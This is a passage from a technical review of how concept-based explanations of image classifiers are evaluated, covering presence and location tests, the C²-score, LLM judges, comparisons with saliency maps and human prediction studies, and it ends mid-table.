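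Class information can also reach the class predictor without being captured in the concept scores. A CEM computes a score and a vector for each concept, and the class predictor takes the vectors as input. The CEM in the audit identified 76.9% of the species, while a linear classifier recovered 69.7% from its scores and 75.0% from its vectors. An explanation that lists only the scores therefore leaves out part of what the model used.

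Even a small field of view doesn't guarantee that a score depends on the right part. This is easy to check in BagNet-33 because each score comes from one identifiable square. When the model was trained on the species labels, the square was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is the most distinctive part of many birds, so under species labels a head feature predicts "striped tail" well. Training on the original annotations reduced this bias, with 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but the square was close to the correct part for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

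### A false detection or a true report of a mistake?

An explanation can name a concept that is absent from the image and still be right about the model, as with "long bill" in the bottleneck example. The tests of presence compare the explanation only with the image, so they can't show whether the classifier or the explainer made the mistake.

The answer depends partly on how the explainer obtains its scores. For the redstart, "white throat" correctly reports what the post-hoc CBM computed, but it may be wrong about the original ResNet-18. The CBM correctly identified 59.1% of the birds and the original network 75.4%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16% of the photographs. Similarly, when CLIP wrongly detects a concept, we can be sure the classifier made the same mistake only if it computes its classes from CLIP's scores.

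Answering the question further requires experiments on the model, such as hiding the part of the image that a concept refers to and checking whether its score changes. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant part of each bird and found that CEM's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of only 0.034. Blurring a random area had half that effect. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of the cases. The scores did not reflect whatever had changed the prediction, so they were not a reliable record of the model's mistakes either. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes a similar test that blacked out a box around each concept. According to Saralajew and colleagues' summary, label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of their concept scores.

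With BagNet-33, by contrast, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135. These results and the squares that produced the scores suggest a third possibility besides a mistaken classifier and a faulty explainer. The "striped tail" score may be a real part of the computation but have the wrong name, because it measures something about the head.

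The other useful experiment is to remove the concept's direction from the classifier's activations and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction. The two experiments together can tell the three cases apart, at least in principle:

| What happened | Hide the throat in the image | Remove the "white throat" direction from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier took something on the throat for white feathers | Score falls | Prediction changes |
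| The score is real but measures another part of the bird | Score barely changes | Prediction changes |
| The explainer reported something the classifier didn't use | Score may or may not fall | No more change than for a random direction |

Both experiments have the problems of masking and removal described earlier. The predicted label can also stay the same because other evidence is sufficient, so the change in the logit is more informative than the change in the label.

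Repeating the explanation is an easier but weaker check. If "white throat" disappears from the explanation when the researchers retrain the CAV with different example images, the explainer is probably at fault, since the classifier hasn't changed. If it stays, the cause may still be a fault that all the explainers share, such as training labels that list a concept for every photograph of a species.

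## How can explanations be checked when the images have no concept labels?

All the tests of presence and location so far relied on labels or outlines made by people, but concepts that an algorithm extracts from a model's activations often match none of them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's concepts with PartImageNet, a dataset in which people outlined the main parts of animals and objects. One concept highlights the masts of ships, which the dataset doesn't outline. Another highlights the blaze on a dog's face, but the dataset outlines only larger parts such as the head.

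Low overlap with the annotations can therefore result from the annotations rather than from a poor explanation. If the blaze covers a tenth of the head, a map that outlines the blaze perfectly has an intersection over union of 0.1 with the head. The mast concept would score zero no matter how well it worked.

### Measuring consistency without labels

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose the C²-score, which measures whether a concept picks out similar things in different images. It needs no names or outlines because it judges similarity with DINOv2, whose feature vectors tend to be alike for corresponding parts of different objects. The calculation has four steps:

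1. Compute a DINOv2 feature vector f_p for every pixel p of an image. A second network, LoftUp, sharpens DINOv2's coarse grid to full resolution. The researchers then subtract the dataset's average vector, because otherwise even unrelated pixels look somewhat alike.
2. Scale the concept's map m_k so that it sums to one, and use it to average the features: E_k(I) = Σ_p m_k(p) f_p. The result describes what the concept highlighted in image I.
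3. Compare these vectors across all pairs of different images, giving more weight to images where the concept is more active:

   consistency_k = Σ_{I≠J} s_k(I) s_k(J) cos(E_k(I), E_k(J))

Here s_k(I) is image I's share of the concept's total activation.
4. Average the consistency over all concepts and subtract the consistency of a random concept, which has a random map on every image.

Suppose a concept is active in three images, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cosine similarity is 0.8 between the first and second images, 0.6 between the first and third, and 0.4 between the second and third. Each pair counts twice, so the consistency is 2 × (0.12 + 0.06 + 0.024) = 0.41. Even if all three similarities were 1, the consistency would be only 0.62, because the formula leaves out each image's comparison with itself and doesn't rescale the remaining weights. This puts rare concepts at a disadvantage.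 A concept that is equally active in five images, the fewest the researchers allow, can't score above 0.8.

In the last block of a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts had an average C²-score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the raw channels of a B-cos network. In a middle block of a DenseNet-121, the scores were 0.39 and 0.11.

Part of this gain may also come from the choice of random baseline. A random concept has a consistency of 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 if the images all come from one class, because photographs of the same class resemble each other whichever pixels the map highlights. The researchers subtract 0.40 for methods with class-specific concepts, such as CRAFT, but only 0.0005 for FaCT, whose vocabulary covers all classes. A FaCT concept that responded to a single class and highlighted random pixels would therefore score about 0.40, which is above FaCT's actual average.

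Some of the improvement over raw channels may therefore come from concepts that respond to fewer classes rather than from better maps. This can't explain all of it, since concepts such as "helmet" and "muzzle" occur in many classes and also score high. Keeping each concept's images and randomizing only its maps would separate the two effects.

The C²-score agrees fairly well with people's impressions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable FaCT's concepts were, then compared each volunteer's ranking of late-layer concepts with the ranking by consistency. The rank correlation was positive for all 38, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20. However, the volunteers were rating interpretability, and the researchers acknowledge that a study designed to test the C²-score itself could be more informative.

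A consistent concept can still have the wrong name, since the C²-score doesn't depend on names. When the researchers named some of FaCT's concepts automatically, they chose "flexible" as the best of three suggestions for the concept they describe as "limbs".

A consistent concept can also get a high score when the classifier ignores it, because the score uses activations and not contributions. A "water" concept that highlighted every pond would score well even if its weight for every class were zero. The score can also be low for a concept that a person would recognize immediately. For example, a "yellow" concept might highlight a bus, a lemon and a canary, and DINOv2 could give these very different vectors.

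### Asking a multimodal model what is in the picture

Checking a concept's name requires relating words to images, so researchers increasingly use multimodal language models, which accept both, as judges. The *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (LCBM), from August 2025, is a CBM trained to base each concept score on the relevant region of the image. To test it, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether each of the concepts that contributed most to a prediction was in the image. They used 1,000 images per dataset and up to ten concepts per image, or five for the ImageNet animals.

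They also tested three other CBMs that need no human concept labels: the label-free CBM; LaBo, which classifies images directly from CLIP's scores; and VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to find concepts in its training images. The table shows precision, the percentage of top concepts that GPT-4o judged to be present.

| Model | CUB birds | ImageNet animals | Cars | Skin diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
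| Label-free CBM | 44.7 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 46.8 |
| LaBo | 72.8 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 48.7 |
| VLG-CBM | 68.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 | 50.5 |
| LCBM | 76.6 | 76.1 | 65.5 | 53.3 |

Even for the best model, GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the top concepts on birds and nearly half on skin diseases, although the researchers had instructed it to avoid being strict, accept partial matches and answer yes if unsure. A grayish-brown bird, for example, should count as having both a "gray feather" and a "brown feather". The researchers explain that this leniency makes the answers less random, and when they ranked LaBo's concepts by its fixed CLIP scores, repeated tests differed by less than half a percentage point.

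GPT-4o can answer consistently and still accept too many concepts. It would help to know how often it accepts concepts drawn at random from the vocabulary, because a precision of 76% would be much less impressive if that rate were 60%. GPT-4o also wrote the vocabulary and matched its concepts to the classes. If it recognizes a species and assumes the usual features are present, it could make the same mistake as the CBMs it is supposed to check.

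The researchers repeated the test on CUB with the dataset's own concepts and human labels. The three models they included ranked in the same order as before, but precision fell by 13 to 21 points, to 62.8% for LCBM, 55.2% for VLG-CBM and 23.7% for the label-free CBM. The drop may be due to GPT-4o's leniency, the different concept vocabulary or errors in CUB's labels.

Precision also doesn't measure what an explanation leaves out. For each bird, the researchers had GPT-4o check which of its species' typical concepts were visible in the image. LCBM's highest-scoring concepts included 41% of the visible concepts, and the label-free CBM's included 14%.

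### Rating whole explanations

A judge can also rate an explanation as a whole. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5 model grade explanations on nine criteria, such as whether every claim is visible in the image. Three researchers graded 192 of the same explanations. The rank correlation between the model's grades and the researchers' average was above 0.60 for six of the nine criteria, so how far the model can replace human graders depends on the criterion.

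*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) collected more human judgments to validate a panel of judges for CBMs. It used 100 images each from CUB, ImageNet-100 and Places365, a dataset of scenes. For each image, people compared explanations from three models, two at a time. The models were the label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite, which uses a revised training procedure. Each explanation listed up to five concepts with their shares of the contribution to the predicted class. Three people, mostly students, judged each of the 900 comparisons, either choosing the more useful explanation or calling the two equally good or equally bad.

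All three people agreed on only 31.4% of the comparisons, counting both kinds of tie as one answer. Picking among the three answers at random would have produced agreement on 11%. Two of the three agreed on 56.4%, and each person gave a different answer on 12.1%. People evidently share some sense of what makes a good explanation, but one person's preference is a poor standard for testing a judge.

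The panel's five judges are small open-weight models from the InternVL, Qwen and Gemma families. Each receives the image, the correct class, the predicted class and one explanation, and rates the explanation from 1 to 9. The panel's score is the sum of the five ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1. Karadag and colleagues used the human data to choose among rating scales and ways of combining the judges, not to train them.

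They also tried showing the judges two explanations at once, as in the human study. Swapping the order of the explanations changed which one the judge preferred in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the judge, so they had the judges rate each explanation separately.

| Comparisons | Panel agrees with people | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer one explanation | 70.7% | 50% |
| The same, where people are unanimous | 83.3% | 50% |
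| Ties included | 56.9% | 34.9% |

The panel is clearly better than chance, but it contradicts or misses nearly three in ten clear human preferences. The results also come from fewer than 900 comparisons. The first row includes only images with a clear preference in all three comparisons, and the published percentages fit a total of 297 comparisons on 99 images, which gives a margin of error of at least 5 points either way. The unanimous row could be based on as few as 24 comparisons.

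The same human judgments were used to choose the panel and to measure its agreement, which tends to inflate the result. The effect is probably small here, because adding up the ratings gave 67.3% on the two shorter scales and was the best method on all three scales. When ties were included, one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, did slightly better alone (57.5%) than the whole panel.

Karadag and colleagues then used the panel to rank five models, including two that were not in the human study: CaBM, which uses a written caption of the image as its bottleneck, and V2C-CBM, another recent CBM.

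| Model | CUB | ImageNet-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.709 | 0.737 | – |
| VLG-CBM | 0.590 | 0.553 | 0.582 |
| CBM-Suite | 0.491 | 0.550 | 0.605 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.596 |
| V2C-CBM | 0.309 | 0.371 | – |

V2C-CBM is the most accurate of the five on ImageNet-100, at 84.1%, but its explanations score lowest. With 100 images per dataset, several of the gaps between explanation scores, including all those on Places365, are too small to mean much.

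CaBM's lead is large, but nobody checked whether people share the panel's preference for it. Its concepts come from captions, and models trained to write and read such text may rate them higher than people would. CBX-Bench also shares authors with CaBM and CBM-Suite, the two models that rank first on its datasets. An independent human comparison that included CaBM would address both concerns.

### Plausible to a judge or faithful to the model?

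The main objection to these ratings is that the judges know nothing about the classifier's computation. Suppose two CBMs explain the hummingbird photograph with the same list, headed by "red throat". The score for "red throat" depends on the throat in one CBM, but in the other it depends on the species and would stay the same if the throat were hidden. The judges receive the same inputs in both cases, so they have no basis for rating one explanation above the other. Better judges or more human ratings would not solve this, because the people in the study had no access to the computation either.

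Such a judge rates plausibility. The CBX-Bench prompt lists "concept faithfulness" as a criterion but defines it as whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance". Karadag and colleagues themselves caution that a top rank doesn't prove an explanation is fully faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg drew the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), they argue that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgment.

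Rating plausibility can also penalize an explainer for accurately revealing a classifier's flaws. Canizales and colleagues sorted their sets of concepts by plausibility and found that a significant share were only partly plausible. These sets mixed relevant concepts with ones that only often appear with the class, such as water in images of ships. If a classifier relies on water to recognize ships, an explainer that leaves out the water could get a better rating while hiding that flaw.

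Judges may also give too much weight to convincing text. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 multimodal models to judge proposed answers to questions about images. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, the models rejected it 12.7 percentage points less often on average. They were grading answers rather than lists of concepts, but they also had to check a text against an image.

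The objection is weaker for GPT-4o's test of presence, because whether a concept is visible depends only on the image. For the overall ratings, CBX-Bench lacks a simple control to show how much plausibility alone can raise them. A language model could list five typical concepts for the predicted class without access to the classifier or the photograph. If the panel rated these lists as highly as real explanations, its scores would be weak evidence about the classifiers.

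### Automatic outlines as ground truth

Researchers need an outline of a concept before they can hide it to test whether the classifier used it. When no one has drawn an outline, they use a segmentation model. Elisha and colleagues evaluate ConEx partly by hiding and revealing concepts outlined by SAM, a general segmentation model. Tokas and colleagues get their ground truth for COCO-Stuff from Grounded-SAM, which combines SAM with a detector that draws a box around anything named in a text prompt.

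Tokas and colleagues measured the detector's error on 1,000 images from COCO, using concepts for which people had already drawn boxes. They tried 16 combinations of settings, and the best produced boxes with an average intersection over union of 0.67 with the human boxes. If two boxes are the same size, each then covers about 80% of the other, so masking the detector's box would leave about a fifth of the human box visible and hide an equal area outside it.

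A misplaced box, like a misplaced concept map, can credit the concept with a neighboring object's effect. It can also hide a real effect. If the visible fifth contains the feature the classifier relies on, the prediction barely changes and the concept looks unimportant.

The 0.67 applies to the boxes, not the outlines SAM then draws inside them. It also comes from everyday objects on COCO's list, such as dogs and bicycles. Much of the vocabulary in the actual test is parts, materials and colors, which are probably harder to find. The error for those concepts is unknown because there are no human boxes to compare with.

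Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM's outlines, which come from the newer SAM 3, with human outlines of whole objects in ImageNet-S. For ResNet-50, 65% of the highlighting fell inside the human outline. This figure doesn't measure SAM 3's accuracy alone, because the researchers first multiplied each outline by a Grad-CAM map of the classifier. They also scored only the concept whose name best matched the class, so the result is weak evidence of how well OCCAM outlines parts such as beaks or feathers.

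A method and its test can share errors if both rely on similar segmentation models. ConEx builds its concept vectors from GroundedSAM's outlines, and its evaluation uses outlines from SAM. If both models regularly included part of the cheek in "floppy ears", the concept vector would contain the cheek, and hiding the cheek would count as hiding the ears, so the test would not reveal the mistake. Hide and Seek has less of this problem because it finds concepts with SigLIP.

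Human labels can also be wrong. When Tokas and colleagues got inconsistent results with Broden, a widely used collection of labeled concept images, they inspected the concepts that SigLIP recognized worst and found errors in the labels. They dropped 27 of the 170 concepts, including "beak", "eye" and "mouth". Because they inspected only the worst-recognized concepts, the labels for the remaining 143 may contain errors too.

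## How do concept scores compare with saliency maps in content and in tests?

A saliency map divides credit for a prediction among locations in the image, while a list of concept contributions divides it among visual properties. Both can be right about the same prediction even if they have little in common.

### Four ways to make a saliency map

Gradient saliency is the simplest method. It takes the derivative of the class logit z_c with respect to each pixel x_i:

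s_i = |∂z_c / ∂x_i|

A high value means a slight change to the pixel would change the logit a lot. Because of the absolute value, the map doesn't show whether the pixel counted for or against the class.

Grad-CAM, described earlier, instead adds up a later layer's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients for the class, which gives a coarser map.

LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs. LIME splits the image into regions, hides random subsets of them and records the class probability each time. It then fits a linear model that uses the visible regions to predict this probability, and each region's coefficient is its score. SHAP estimates Shapley values using the same formula as for concepts, but applies it to regions or pixels. Both methods have the drawbacks of masking described earlier.

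### Row sums and column sums

Suppose a bird classifier's logit can be split by concept and by region at the same time:

| Concept | Head | Wing | Background | Sum (concept score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Stripes | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum (saliency) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

A saliency map gives the column sums, so the wing ranks first. Concept scores are the row sums, so "red" gets all the credit. The map doesn't show that half of the wing's effect comes from stripes, and the concept scores don't show that most of the effect of "red" comes from the head.

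Neither explanation shows effects that cancel out. The head gets 1 in the saliency map, the same as the background, although the two largest effects in the table are both on the head. "Stripes" gets a concept score of 0, as if it had no effect, although it lowered the logit by 2 on the head and raised it by 2 elsewhere.

Showing both explanations side by side doesn't reveal how much each concept contributed in each region. If "red" contributed 1, 2 and 1 in the three regions and "stripes" contributed nothing anywhere, none of the sums would change. With 100 concepts and 196 patches, the table has 19,600 entries, but its sums give only 295 independent numbers. Showing the individual entries would require a separate effect map for each concept.

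Real saliency methods match the column sums to different degrees. LRP and the B-cos explanations come closest because they divide the logit among the pixels. SHAP values match the sums if the effects of the regions add up. Grad-CAM computes a similar table, with channels in place of concepts, but shows only the column sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the logit is to each pixel, so its values needn't resemble the sums.

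### A basketball photograph classified as volleyball

For the photograph that FaCT misclassified as volleyball, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew one B-cos heatmap for the "volleyball" logit and one for the "basketball" logit. They point out that the heatmaps don't make clear why the model confused the two sports. A bright area on a player's chest, for example, could mean the jersey, the number on it or the player's pose.

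The concepts explained more, because "ball" and "jersey" contributed to both logits and are common to both sports. The images that activate "jersey" most strongly include both volleyball and basketball.

The researchers also explained the photograph with CRAFT, using a ResNet-50. Both of CRAFT's class-specific lists contained what looks like a floor concept, but the explanation did not connect the two concepts.

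The shared concepts explain why both logits were high, but not why the "volleyball" logit was higher. Subtracting one heatmap from the other would show which parts of the photograph favored volleyball, and would be a stronger alternative to the concepts than two separate heatmaps. The researchers also selected the six displayed concepts from the top 12 for each logit, and in this example they didn't test whether removing any of them would correct the prediction.

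### PACE's benchmark

In their 2024 work on PACE, Wang and colleagues compared it with CRAFT and four saliency methods. These were SHAP, LIME, gradient saliency and adversarial gradient integration (AGI), which adds up gradients along paths between the image and altered versions that the model misclassifies. The researchers explained a vision transformer, ViT-Base, on the artificial color images, the flower photographs, CUB and a dataset of 196 car models. Each method had to express its explanation of an image as a vector θ with K entries, which the researchers scored on three measures:

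- **Faithfulness** is the accuracy of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, that predicts the transformer's label from θ. The researchers train it on the training images and test it on new ones.
- **Stability** is ‖θ − θ′‖ / ‖θ‖, where θ′ is the explanation of an altered copy of the image. Lower values are better.
- **Sparsity** is the share of entries in θ that are smaller than 0.1/K, a tenth of their size in a completely flat distribution. Higher values are better.

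The table shows faithfulness on each dataset and the averages of the other two measures.

| Method | Color | Flower | Cars | CUB | Average stability | Average sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 2.02 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| AGI | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1.74 | 0.04 |
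| CRAFT | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.85 | 0.23 |
| PACE | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

PACE leads in faithfulness by a large margin on the flowers and a smaller one on the birds, but ties with gradient saliency on the cars. Even the tied score of 0.50 means θ carries a lot of information about the label, since guessing among 196 car models would be right about 0.5% of the time.

PACE was much more stable than the other methods. It scored between 0.05 and 0.12 on the three sets of photographs (lower is more stable), while gradient saliency scored between 0.43 and 0.48. LIME was slightly sparser than PACE on the flowers (0.54 against 0.48) and the cars (0.52 against 0.49).

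### What the measures reward

A program that only repeated the transformer's label would explain nothing, yet it would beat PACE on all three measures. For CUB, its θ could have 200 entries, one per species, with a 1 for the predicted species and zeros elsewhere. The logistic regression could then recover the label every time, θ would stay the same whenever the label did, and 99.5% of the entries would be zero.

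PACE infers θ partly from this label. The saliency methods have a similar advantage. Gradient saliency, for example, needs the class to select which logit to differentiate. Each faithfulness score may therefore partly measure how easily the logistic regression can recover a label that the explainer received. Running PACE on the test images without its label term would show how much the label contributes to its score.

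Even without this problem, the measure would show only that θ predicts the label, and the hummingbird's pond could predict the label without affecting the transformer. A correct explanation can also get a low score. Suppose the transformer distinguishes species by the shape of the beak. An accurate saliency map would then highlight the beak in every photograph, so a logistic regression could learn little about the species from the maps.

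In the benchmark, Wang and colleagues treat the saliency outputs as "quasi-concept" vectors with 768 entries, the length of the transformer's embeddings, rather than as the maps people see. The image has only 196 patches, so the entries probably refer to dimensions of the embedding rather than places in the image. In terms of the table for "red" and "stripes", both kinds of method then report row sums, where the rows are learned concepts for PACE and raw dimensions for the saliency methods. PACE's 100 concepts summarize the label at least as well as the 768 raw dimensions, but how they compare with a heatmap remains open.

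CRAFT's faithfulness on the three sets of photographs is no better than guessing, probably because its vocabularies differ from class to class, so a single logistic regression can't use the entries in θ. The low score is therefore weak evidence against CRAFT's concepts. Fel and colleagues' deletion tests of CRAFT are more informative, because they measure how the output changes when a concept is removed.

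The stability test favors PACE because PACE is trained to produce similar concepts for an image and its altered copy, while the saliency methods have no comparable training. PACE's training and the test both follow the same earlier work on contrastive learning, which trains models on pairs of altered images, in how they alter the images.

The stability measure also depends on the length of the vectors. If a method's vector for the copy were five times its vector for the original, the stability would be 4, even though the entries would rank in the same order. PACE's shares always sum to one, so they can't all grow together. Even so, LIME does seem to be unstable, since its scores of 1.45 to 1.80 are worse than the 1.41 that two perpendicular vectors of equal length would get.

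To interpret PACE's stability, we would need to know how much its θ differs between two unrelated photographs. If the typical distance were also about 0.05, the stability would mean only that θ hardly ever changes. PACE's faithfulness rules out a constant θ, but θ could still vary very little, because a logistic regression can use very small differences.

The sparsity percentages understate PACE's advantage. On the flowers, LIME's 0.54 leaves about 353 of 768 entries above the threshold, while PACE's 0.48 leaves 52 of 100 concepts. PACE's explanation is much shorter, but still longer than most people would want to read for one image.

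### ConEx against saliency methods

Elisha and colleagues compare ConEx with saliency methods more directly. ConEx adds up its weighted concept maps into one map, which they test like any other saliency map. The insertion test starts with an empty image and reveals the pixels from highest to lowest on the map. The deletion test starts with the full image and removes pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the class probability, so a good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

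They also used FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The dataset's creators can generate the same bird without its beak, so the test doesn't need masks. The table shows the insertion and deletion scores for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, followed by three FunnyBirds scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
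|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.0 | 15.5 | – | – | – |
| RISE | 54.0 | 13.3 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.8 | 12.7 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| AblationCAM | 56.3 | 12.4 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score-CAM | 56.9 | 12.0 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| IIA | 58.0 | 9.5 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| ConEx | 59.1 | 8.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

RISE hides random parts of the image. AblationCAM and Score-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that don't use gradients. IIA (iterated integrated attributions) adds up gradients along a path of altered inputs.

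ConEx had the best insertion and deletion scores for all nine combinations of three datasets and three CNNs. Its lead over IIA was small, at 0.5 to 1.3 points for insertion and 0.4 to 1.4 points for deletion.

These two tests use only the order of the pixels, so swapping the names "yellow beak" and "black eye" would not change the scores. The results show that an explainer can build its map from concepts without making the map worse, but not that the concepts are correct.

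The deletion test may also favor ConEx because both remove pixels and measure the class probability. ConEx weights each concept by the drop in that probability when the concept's region is blanked out. Elisha and colleagues found the same trends with five ways of filling the removed areas, including noise and blur, but all five alter the image artificially.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced LRP in ConEx with other saliency methods and compared each version with the saliency method alone. Using concepts raised the insertion score from 47.5 to 57.0 for SHAP, from 54.9 to 58.7 for Grad-CAM and from 58.4 to 59.0 for IIA. The deletion scores also improved.

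These gains may not require concepts. ConEx keeps only concepts whose outlines overlap the object enough, so multiplying by their maps moves the highlighting away from the background. Multiplying a saliency map by a plain outline of the object might produce much of the same gain, so it would be a useful control. The researchers also write that ConEx improves considerably on LRP alone, but they don't list LRP's scores in the tables, so the size of that improvement is unclear.

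If a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, a faithful map should show it. Elisha and colleagues nevertheless take the insertion and deletion scores to confirm that ConEx excludes spurious correlations.

In FunnyBirds, the correctness score compares the attribution of each part with the drop in the logit when the part is missing:

correctness = ½ + ½ρ

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over the images. ConEx's score of 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for IIA and 0.12 for Grad-CAM. ConEx ranks the parts better than the saliency methods do, but its ranking agrees only weakly with the parts' measured effects.

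Completeness combines several checks, such as whether the parts an explanation marks as important are enough to preserve the prediction. Contrastivity tests whether the explanations for two classes each give more weight to the parts typical of their own class. An explainer that drew the same map for both classes would score 0, and one whose maps differed only at random would score about 0.5, so ConEx's 0.92 is a strong result.

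However, ConEx had an advantage because the researchers gave it the five parts as its concepts. The saliency methods had no information about the parts, and the benchmark added up their pixel scores within each one. ConEx might do less well with a vocabulary that matches the tested parts less closely.

### Faults that concept maps inherit

Saliency methods produce many of the concept maps. For example, the maps of CRAFT's chain-saw concepts come from Grad-CAM, and ConEx uses LRP for its effect maps. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues argue that such maps may be unfaithful even if the concepts are good, because saliency methods can be unfaithful. They cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and colleagues.

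Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and computed the saliency maps again. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the weights are randomized. Some methods produced similar maps for trained and random networks, as summarized in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025). Guided Grad-CAM was among the methods that failed, while Grad-CAM passed.

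This affects the earlier results on whether CBMs locate their concepts correctly. The standard CBM's location score was much higher with Guided Grad-CAM than with Grad-CAM, but part of the difference may be because Guided Grad-CAM tends to trace the edges in a picture regardless of what the network has learned.

Insensitivity to the weights could be an even bigger problem for concept maps. When an explainer applies a saliency method to a concept's score, the concept's direction acts as the network's last layer. A method that barely responds to the last layer would therefore draw almost the same map for "red throat" and "long bill". Researchers could check for this by replacing the concept's direction with a random one and seeing whether the map changes.

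Later researchers found more methods that fail the randomization check, but also found weaknesses in the check. In 2020, Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf reported that many methods that modify the backward pass, including common versions of LRP, produce maps that don't depend on the network's later layers. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps can easily pass a randomization check. They also found that channels with large activations tend to remain influential after the layers above them are randomized, so even a good map may still partly resemble the original. The check therefore provides only weak evidence about a method, whether the method passes or its maps stay somewhat similar after randomization.

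ConEx is partly protected from these faults because it computes its presence maps directly from the activations. If its LRP scores didn't depend on the class, multiplying them by the presence maps would still highlight the concept, but the result would be a detection map that looked like an effect map. ConEx's contrastivity score of 0.92 is evidence that its maps do depend on the class, at least for FunnyBirds, because a map that ignored the class couldn't score that high. Elisha and colleagues don't report a test with randomized weights, which would check this dependence on real photographs.

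Elisha and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which maps that combine attention across layers were diffuse and failed standard faithfulness tests. PACE doesn't combine layers this way, but it weights patches by the final layer's attention, so θ will misrepresent which patches mattered if those weights do.

Concepts allow a test that a single heatmap doesn't, because they recur across images. Herdt and Otero Baguer used a saliency method at a hidden layer to select activations that support a class, then used NMF to extract six concepts from them. For each concept, they took the best-matching small crop from images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They stacked the six crops into one picture and ran the classifier on it. For "basketball", the crops came from images the classifier had labeled as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon, a rugby ball and, twice, a volleyball.

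A ResNet-50 assigned the stacked picture to the intended class for 71% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes when the concepts came from its last convolutional layer, but for only 30% when they came from an earlier layer. Random guessing would succeed for about 0.1%, so the last-layer concepts must capture much of what the classifier responds to, even though a saliency method helped to select them. But the test applies to whole classes. A classifier that recognizes "basketball" from six crops may have relied on only one of those concepts, or none, in a particular photograph.

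## Do people understand a classifier better with concepts than with saliency maps?

The best direct evidence comes from Fel and colleagues' tests of CRAFT, where the results depended on the task. In one task, people shown concepts with concept maps predicted a classifier's answers far better than people shown saliency maps. In another, the best saliency maps worked about as well. In a third, people did worse with concepts than with no explanation. More recent studies mostly measure something other than understanding.

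### Recognition, preference and prediction

Suppose an explanation of the hummingbird photograph ranks "red throat" first. In a recognition test, people try to identify the highlighted concept. In a preference test, they choose which of several explanations they find clearest or most useful. In a prediction test, they say how they expect the classifier to label a new photograph, such as one of a hummingbird seen from behind. Researchers use "simulatability" to mean how well an explanation helps people make these predictions.

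Of these, only prediction tests whether people have learned something about the classifier. People can recognize a red throat immediately and like an explanation that mentions it, even if the classifier ignores throats.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026), which attributes predictions to regions rather than single pixels, used the two easier tests with 43 participants. They first saw one heatmap beside a copy of the photograph that showed only the highlighted region, and named the object. Every method revealed the same amount of the photograph, so none gained an advantage by showing more. Participants then saw the full photograph with its correct label and chose the clearest heatmap. Participants never had to predict the classifier's answer, so a method could do well by highlighting whatever people use to recognize the object. The human judgments behind CBX-Bench are also preferences.

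### CRAFT's prediction experiments

Fel and colleagues followed a procedure that Julien Colin, Thomas Fel and others had published in 2021. They recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. They could look back at the images they had studied, which reduced the role of memory. The researchers excluded people who failed a practice session, a quiz about the instructions or an attention check.

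The tasks posed different difficulties:

- **Husky or wolf:** The classifier relies on a bias that people can discover. In the original version of this task, the bias was snow in the background of the wolf pictures.
- **Leaves:** The classifier sorts leaves using visual cues that are hard for untrained people to find.
- **Red fox or kit fox:** The classifier makes mistakes that are hard to explain.

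The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three sessions.

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
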